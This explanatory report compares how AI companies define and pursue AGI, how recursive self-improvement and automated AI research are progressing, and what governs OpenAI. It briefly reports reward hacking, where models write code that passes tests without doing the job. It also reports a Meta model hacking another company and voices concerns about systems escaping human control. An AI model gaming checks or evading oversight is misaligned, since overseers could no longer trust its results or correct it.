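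- Its developer can run millions of copies on the computers used to train it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some of them specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". (This phrase has probably attracted as much hype as the term he was trying to avoid.)

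Amodei's "powerful AI" differs from AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. A system could meet the charter's definition by doing most valuable jobs a little better than the people who do them now, while powerful AI has to beat the best people at anything they could do from a computer. It also has to be fast and exist in large numbers, so a single slow machine as clever as Einstein would not qualify. In these respects powerful AI is closer to superintelligence. The physical requirements are lower, because the model does not need to be able to fix a sink as long as it can operate a robot that someone else has built.

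Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2025, according to The Free Press Journal, he expected AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task in two or three years, which is a lower bar than a country of geniuses. A year later he wrote that there was a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years, meaning 2027 or early 2028, and a very strong chance of it within the next few years. His earliest date is now about a year later than it was in 2024, while Hassabis's has moved closer. Amodei has always presented his date as a possibility, so he won't have been wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026.

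He wants the benefits to reach everyone, including the billions of people now living in poverty. He is less sure how that would work once AI can do nearly all jobs more cheaply than people. He thinks a universal basic income might be part of the answer, but probably a small part, and he expects society to need an arrangement nobody has worked out yet.

Amodei thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. He doesn't want them to decide alone how AI is used, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that society must have a say. But he doubts that governments can keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the same essay argues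 that governments should have the authority to intervene when a company deploys an AI system that poses significant risks.

He has come to favor stricter regulation over the past year. In January 2026 he wanted limited rules, kept as simple as possible, until there was stronger evidence of danger. By November he was proposing laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

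In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop "if we ever came to believe differently". The context suggests that he means the belief about safety.

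This is a clearer commitment to stop than anything Altman wrote in April, but it depends on what Anthropic's own leaders believe. They have strong reasons to keep believing they can build AI safely, and Amodei does not say what evidence would change their minds. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Outlook India's summary, it requires additional safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability and risk, so it mainly sets conditions for continuing development.

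### The three companies compared

The dates that Amodei and Hassabis give for AGI bear on OpenAI's 2018 promise. If AGI is two or three years away and Anthropic or Google DeepMind might build it first, one of them could soon have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and both would claim to be safety-conscious. OpenAI could point out that neither man predicted that his own company would get there first, and that Amodei's "decent chance" may be well below 50%. It could also say that it is ahead. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get there first and the promise no longer applies.

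| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| System it aims for | AGI, defined by valuable work in 2018 and as "generally smarter than humans" in 2023 | AGI with the full cognitive range of the human brain | "Powerful AI", with millions of fast copies that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields |
| Who should benefit | All of humanity, largely through cheap and wide access | Everyone, largely through scientific discoveries | Everyone, including the world's poorest people |
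| Who should decide how it is used | Democratic processes as well as AI companies, with wide freedom for users | Humanity in general, with detailed rules only after people understand AI better | Society and democratic governments as well as AI companies |
| What would make it stop | A serious unsolved safety problem, until it is solved; the 2018 promise to assist a rival is still in the charter | No specific condition, though Hassabis supports slowing down | Ceasing to believe that it is possible to build AI safely |
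| When it expects the system | No date in its charter, 2023 plan or April 2026 principles | 2028 or 2029, according to Hassabis in October 2026 | Possibly 2027 or early 2028, according to Amodei in January 2026 |

The three missions differ mostly in wording about who should benefit. "AGI" and "powerful AI" also overlap a good deal, although Amodei's system is harder to build. The companies differ more on how to keep AI from giving a few people too much power. OpenAI relies heavily on giving as many people as possible access to AI, while Anthropic puts more weight on careful developers, government oversight and keeping authoritarian states from building it first. Hassabis says less about power than either company and more about what he wants to discover.

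## What do the other companies say they want, and which reject the goal?

Meta has explained its aims in more detail than most of the remaining companies, mainly in two documents by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Others have published little more than a founding statement or a speech, and a few well-known AI companies say they are not trying to build AGI.

### Meta

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted everyone to have their own. At the time, Meta defined superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). The definition in Meta's 2026 annual report is easier to meet. It leaves out "in every way", so it no longer clearly excludes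 a system that beats people at most things but fails at a few.

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026), Zuckerberg describes a product that would give everyone an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that knows their goals and works on them around the clock. He gives everyday uses from his own life: his agent monitors his sleep, watches him train and plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends. He expects the larger benefits to come from inventions, such as new drugs, and from people starting businesses without having to raise money or hire large teams.

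He also predicts that employment will grow over time. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so people will use it to invent valuable new things before they use it to automate existing jobs. This is a reason to think that people would still have work, but not that the work would pay well, because an employer has no reason to pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same job.

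In 2025 Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". That doesn't fit what OpenAI now says, since Altman also wants to put AGI in as many people's hands as possible. Meta would offer everyone a free version and auction extra computing power, so a large company could still use far more superintelligence than someone on the free version.

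Zuckerberg doesn't believe a single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things. He would rather give everyone an agent and let the agents check one another. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer than it is now.

The lawyer is a convenient example because a court has a judge and gives each side a turn, whereas someone can release an engineered virus without waiting for a response. To address that danger, Zuckerberg proposes controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of new medicines. He thinks such attacks have been rare and says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples start to appear, but some people may already have died by then.

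He uses "alignment" to mean that an agent shares its user's goals instead of the company's, within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people won't trust agents that act against their interests, so Meta will have solved alignment if billions of people use and scrutinise its agents. But people can misplace their trust, and an agent that plans meals reliably may not be reliable when it has more power.

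His plan is weakest on recursive self-improvement. He thinks any company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind. He also thinks a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, so one running on a fraction of the world's computers could overpower everyone else. He proposes that companies build enough capacity to stay competitive while committing "the significant majority" to people's own goals.

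A majority of the world's computing power might not be enough. If 10% of it went to a self-improving system that became 100 times as efficient, that system would have about 11 times the effective computing power of the other 90%. Zuckerberg's plan therefore depends on passing the improvements on to everyone's agents quickly, and he doesn't explain how Meta would ensure that.

He doesn't say at what point Meta would stop. He says companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour. He warns that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign rivals, but accepts that a longer delay may be sensible when American companies are well ahead. He would give the government partly trained versions of new models so that it could start fixing weaknesses in critical systems before the models are released. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)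 reported that Meta's independent board would also approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.

Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, rejected Zuckerberg's account of where Meta was heading. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he described Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and urged governments to pause advanced AI development in favour of tools that people can control. Both men say they want to empower people, but they disagree about whether people could still direct a system that surpasses them.

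Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later sounded closer to Aguirre on that question in a long post published on November 22, 2026. Two days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpoge said he had used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

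Wang argued that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate AI research, because it is much less intellectually demanding than proving the hypothesis. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Those gaps may be harder to close than he suggests. A computer can check a proof line by line, but researchers have to run an experiment to find out whether a new drug or training method works.

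He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a system 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field. He called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal points out that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path.

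Wang defended Meta's record in a follow-up that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety and that Zuckerberg had asked all companies to use most of their computing power to serve people. But Zuckerberg had also written that letting an AI system direct its own goals "is not inherently harmful by itself", as long as people hold more power overall. The two positions are compatible if Meta limits self-improvement tightly enough, but neither man has said what the limit should be.

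Meta's leaders have also begun to describe superintelligence as closer. In July 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that it was probably years away, not quarters. In August 2026 he expected people to be using it within the next few years, and by November Wang said it was "arriving".

### xAI, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe". He presented this as a safety plan as well as a scientific aim, arguing that a very curious AI would want to keep humanity around because a world with people in it is more interesting than one without them. This is not reassuring, because an AI could find people interesting and still give them little say in what happens to them, as biologists do with mice. It could also satisfy its curiosity with far fewer than eight billion people.

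Musk has pushed back his forecast. In April 2024, he thought an AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025 or 2026. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he predicted it would arrive by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest.

Microsoft adopted the goal late, partly because a contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI independently until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. Mustafa Suleyman set out Microsoft's aim the next month in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wanted very capable AI that always serves people, works within limits and isn't highly autonomous. His examples of its uses were an AI companion for everyone, expert-level medical diagnosis and cheap clean energy. He also rejected the idea of a race to AGI.

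Some of this is not superintelligence in the usual sense, since a system that diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor could be useless at everything else. Suleyman thought a medical system like this might be two or three years away, but he was not forecasting AGI. He has been clearer than Zuckerberg about stopping, saying in December 2025 that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might escape human control.

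Safe Superintelligence has the simplest plan, which is to build a single product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to improve the system's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They also promised not to sell anything until the system was finished, so that commercial pressure couldn't distract them.

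Sutskever was less certain about this by November 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. He expected that within five to 20 years there would be a system that learns as well as a person and could then surpass people. He also wanted AI to care about all sentient life, including AI itself if it is sentient. That is a much wider group of beneficiaries than "all of humanity", and AI might not put people first.

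Amazon and SoftBank are harder to classify. Amazon has had a division with AGI in its name since 2023, and in December 2024 it opened an AGI laboratory in San Francisco to develop agents. But a name is weak evidence of a company's goals, and most of what Amazon sells is useful without AGI. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, which he defined as AI 10,000 times as clever as people, and that it would arrive within ten years. That goal is explicit, but SoftBank contributes mainly by financing other companies, especially OpenAI.

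### Are Chinese companies racing to AGI?

Some American politicians and executives justify building AGI quickly by saying that China is racing to build it too. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the analyst Selina Xu argued in The New York Times in August 2025 that China was concentrating on applying existing AI, and that Silicon Valley should worry less about superhuman machines.

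The companies' statements support the first reading. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in his July 2024 interview that AGI might be two, five or ten years away but would arrive within our lifetimes. He put research ahead of quick profits and wanted to keep publishing DeepSeek's models openly. Alibaba's Eddie Wu went further in September 2025, calling AGI only a starting point. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then helps them by acting on its own, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Wu presented this last stage, recursive self-improvement, as the goal.

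Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance use similar language. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, says it wants AGI to benefit humanity, much as OpenAI does. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 to pursue AGI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, started Seed Edge, a research programme for long-term work on AGI, in early 2025.

These companies' products look much more ordinary. Alibaba rents out computers, and in the same speech, Wu presented AI models as the next operating system and Alibaba as the supplier of everything needed to run them. Zhipu earned most of its early revenue by installing models on the computers of businesses and government bodies. ByteDance has put much effort into Doubao, a chatbot for the general public. But none of this is strong evidence against an AGI goal, because OpenAI also earns its money from a chatbot and business customers.

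Government policy is better evidence for the second reading. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets without any system close to AGI. Chinese leaders have mentioned AGI, most notably at a Politburo meeting in April 2023, but the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". An official who uses it may mean a model that does many useful jobs rather than one that matches people at everything.

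American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, which makes their priorities harder to judge. A company that spends most of its computing power on customers may not care much about AGI, or it may badly want AGI and not have enough chips. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to the next generation of research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

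It seems most likely that several Chinese companies want to build AGI, while their government mainly wants AI to make the economy more productive. The claim that "China is racing to AGI" treats the companies and the government as a single actor. Liang's ambitions are good evidence of what DeepSeek wants but little evidence of what Beijing would pay for.

### Companies that decline the goal

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs. He objects to the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, so a machine that matched it would not be general. He also doubts that large language models can reach human-level intelligence, and is instead pursuing world models, which are systems that learn to predict how the world behaves.

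LeCun objects more to the term AGI and to his rivals' method than to the goal. His company wants to build systems that understand the physical world, remember what they learn, reason, and plan long sequences of actions. A system that did all this well might meet Hassabis's definition of AGI, and LeCun has long expected machines to surpass people eventually.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, told The New York Times in April 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he didn't believe in AGI. He wanted to give businesses and developers models they could adapt and run themselves. He worried more about American companies' influence over other cultures than about machines taking control.

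The Canadian company Cohere also focuses on business customers, especially those that need to keep their data private. Its co-founder Nick Frosst told The New York Times in May 2025 that today's technology was not enough to reach AGI, because it works by predicting the next word. His objection, unlike Mensch's, could stop applying if the technology changes.

Mistral and Cohere also have commercial reasons to avoid talking about AGI. They have less money for computing than the largest American companies, so they would struggle to win a contest to build the most powerful system. A bank choosing software to read its contracts may also prefer a supplier that talks about security and cost. Both companies still train large language models, however, and improving those models for office work could bring AGI closer even if that isn't their goal.

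## How do the companies expect to reach AGI?

Most companies that say they are building AGI expect to get there by extending the methods behind today's large language models. They train a model on a vast amount of text, then train it again on problems whose answers a computer can check. Next, they connect it to tools so that it can work alone for hours, and then they use it to do AI research. The leading models of 2026 come from the first three steps. The use of models to do AI research has only partly begun, and the shortest forecasts for AGI and superintelligence depend on it.

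### From predicting text to working alone

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the model takes in a passage and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word or fragment and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words from books, websites and computer code. It is hard to predict the last line of a physics solution without doing the physics, so a model that keeps improving has to learn some of the skills needed to write the text.

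Companies like pretraining partly because its results are predictable. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs, estimate how much a model's prediction errors will fall if a company adds data and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But a model that has only been pretrained continues a text as people would probably have written it, including the mistakes they would have made.

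Reinforcement learning on checkable problems trains a model to produce correct answers. The model attempts the same problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or by running the model's code. If three of 16 attempts succeed, the training program makes the choices in those three more likely and the choices in the other 13 less likely. The model doesn't need to be shown a solution, so it can find methods that no person has written down. Models trained this way also learn to reason at length and to go back when an approach fails, because doing so produces more correct answers.

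This method suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a research plan is promising. A model can also learn to fool the checker, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Cunningham and colleagues call the combination of a task, its tools and its checker an environment, and they think developers are only beginning to learn how to build good ones.

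An agent works in a loop. It runs a program or opens a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. Long tasks are difficult because errors build up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. A small gain in reliability can therefore make much longer tasks possible, and so can learning to notice and fix mistakes.

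METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests could measure. Agents have also become good at confirming the results of published papers by rerunning the code on the original data. They managed this about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later were close to the maximum score on the standard test. Agents probably need this skill to make discoveries, though discovery is harder.

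### When would AI research speed itself up?

Companies care so much about automating AI research because each improvement could make the next one easier to find. This is called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from one model's abilities to the next model, while others reserve it for AI that improves with no human help. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) gives several examples of the weaker kind, including AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has proposed improvements to algorithms used in training its own underlying language model. He doubts that such systems are close to improving themselves without continued human direction.

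A simple equation shows why the strength of the feedback matters more than its existence:

rate of progress = k × A^f

Here A is the current level of AI technology, and k is a constant representing the researchers and computers working on it. The exponent f is the strength of the feedback. If f is zero, better AI does not speed up research. If f is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress.

The threshold for acceleration is 1 rather than zero because each doubling of A adds twice as much as the one before, so progress must become twice as fast just to keep the doubling time constant. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

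| Doubling of A | Below the threshold (f = 0.5) | At the threshold (f = 1) | Above the threshold (f = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total for five | 135 months | 60 months | 34 months |

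Below the threshold, AI helps improve itself, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. At the threshold, growth is exponential, so each doubling takes the same time. Above it, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" strictly, to mean capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. Real capabilities can't become infinite, so some limit would have to stop the process, though perhaps only after AI had far surpassed human ability.

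In their own model, A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train an AI model to a given ability. They split the feedback into two effects. The first is that past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect alone is well below the threshold, so those industries have needed ever more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate. AI adds a second effect, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which can then help find better algorithms. The two effects add up, so if the first contributed 0.4, the second would have to contribute more than 0.6 to start a self-sustaining acceleration.

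Cunningham and colleagues then estimated whether AI has reached that point. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort produced 1% more efficiency. Judging by past data, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15% per point.

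The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. If they are right, productivity rose by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the 16-point gain would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive.

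Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful for research, so the latest models may have a stronger effect. In METR's note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is a reason to doubt that the loop was sustaining itself by mid-2026, but it provides little evidence about 2028.

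### What could stall the loop?

A loop can also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training would then need only 45% less computing power, and improving that stage further could never bring the total reduction above 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other stage, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

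Experiments may be one such obstacle. Researchers usually have to train a model to learn whether a new idea works, and clever agents don't make the computers run faster. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of released models took the rest. Some algorithmic improvements also bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, so progress could slow if the supply of chips slowed.

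The easy discoveries may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches is useful at first, but adding more robots like it won't get the higher apples.

AI progress might also speed up only in narrow fields. The loop needs models that are good at improving algorithms, and those models might still be poor at running a hospital or settling a legal dispute. Faster progress in easily checked work could therefore leave a system short of AGI under most definitions companies use. But a narrow system might discover how to make models learn quickly from little data, which would help with almost everything.

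Revenue has the opposite effect, because better models bring in more money to pay for the chips and data needed to train even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues left this feedback loop out of their calibration for simplicity and because its larger effects would be slower.

### How much AI research does AI do?

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had announced the target dates for both systems the previous autumn. OpenAI still expects the automated researcher to work under human supervision,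 and says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

OpenAI itself judged that it had met the first target, and its published figures cover shorter tasks than the definition does. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction.

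OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in a second report, also titled *Research acceleration*. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Their success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

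People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited only people for both models.

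Anthropic rates its research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work, which somewhat overstates its role, because at AL4 a person still sets the task and supervises while the AI does most of it. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher.

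None of it was at AL5, the level at which an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't easily check the result, and it may depend on how well staff documented their work.

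The companies' measures of activity have risen much faster than their measures of progress. Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude writes more than 80% of it, according to the technology site The Decoder. At OpenAI, agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October 2026. Yet OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's own estimate for frontier models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the small difference between them may not reflect a real acceleration.

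Anthropic likewise found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). Any speedup may be delayed, since the work agents did in October will mostly affect models released later. The extra code may also be worth less than the code engineers wrote when they had to write it themselves.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questions Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR also points out that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated, so the absence of AL5 work provides only limited reassurance.

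### How well do agents do research by themselves?

In one Anthropic experiment, nine agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing what they found. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a normal week, and their computing cost about $18,000. The task also had a numerical score, the kind of goal that reinforcement learning prepares models to pursue.

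Agents did less well in a test that METR based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each in computing power, but The Decoder reports that they improved it little. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but frontier companies' own training programs are highly optimised too.

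In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, a task closer to ordinary research. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and both models now have stronger successors. Still, the study tested whether experts would accept the finished work, which counts of code and agent hours don't measure.

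The missing skill may be what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which questions and results are worth pursuing. Evidence on whether AI is acquiring it is mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at points in real projects. The Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which tests judgment in AI safety research, newer models score worse than older ones once a shortcut is removed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests this could reflect a difference in research philosophy, since many of the benchmark's answers are matters of opinion.

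### World models

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs departs from the main route because LeCun thinks more text and computing power will not give language models what they lack, chiefly a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan well. He wants AI to learn mainly from video and other sensory data, as young children do.

LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Sight supplies a great deal of data, but much of it is repetitive, and there may be less to learn from a byte of video than from a byte of text.

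To be useful for planning, a world model has to predict what will happen if the system takes a particular action. LeCun prefers a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which converts video into a more abstract description and predicts how that will change, rather than predicting every pixel. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree, for example, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and it hardly matters. The system can then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one that brings it closest to its goal.

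LeCun's former colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan the movements robot arms needed to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had not seen. This is good evidence that a model can learn useful physics by watching, but moving a cup is much simpler than planning a week's work.

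AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and doesn't expect to sell a product for about five years. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta also work on world models, so if these models succeed, they could become part of the main route to AGI.

### Hybrid architectures

Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, combines several kinds of AI in one system. It keeps facts, goals and programs in a shared network called the Atomspace. A logic engine draws uncertain conclusions from its contents, an evolutionary method generates and tests small programs, and neural networks, including language models, handle perception and speech. Goertzel expects these parts to help one another. For example, if the logic engine has too many possible deductions to try, a neural network could pick out the promising ones.

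In a 2023 paper, Goertzel argued that language models are poor at complex, multi-step reasoning and real originality, and that improving them incrementally would not produce human-level AGI. His criticism of their reasoning has held up poorly, since AI systems now produce long proofs that mathematicians take seriously. He also argued for a separate, lasting memory, and that argument has held up better because today's models still struggle to retain what they learn while doing tasks.

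Hyperon's difficulty is getting its parts to work together. Researchers have been trying to combine logic with learning for decades, and hand-built connections between components have often worked only on small problems. With pretraining and reinforcement learning, by contrast, a company can improve the whole model by training it more. No Hyperon system has yet come close to the breadth of the leading language models, although Goertzel's group has had only a tiny fraction of their developers' computing power.

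## What holds a company to its stated aims?

If one of these methods works, the company that reaches AGI first will already have promised to use it for everyone's benefit. That promise binds the company only if someone outside it can sue, replace the directors or withhold money when the promise is broken. Few of the promises in the companies' charters and essays can be enforced this way. OpenAI faces the most formal outside checks, partly because it started as a charity.

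### OpenAI's non-profit parent

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing. The non-profit controlled it and received all profits above a cap on investors' returns. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in which investors hold ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. It will also receive "significant" additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

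Zvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the non-profit lost heavily, because it had held most of the claim on the profits of a company worth well over $500 billion. It would lose the most if OpenAI succeeded. Under the old ceiling on investors' profits, a company that built AGI and earned trillions would have owed nearly all of that money to the non-profit. Under the new arrangement, roughly three-quarters would go to other shareholders, unless the non-profit's additional shares turn out to be very generous.

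The Foundation still controls OpenAI Group on paper. It appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

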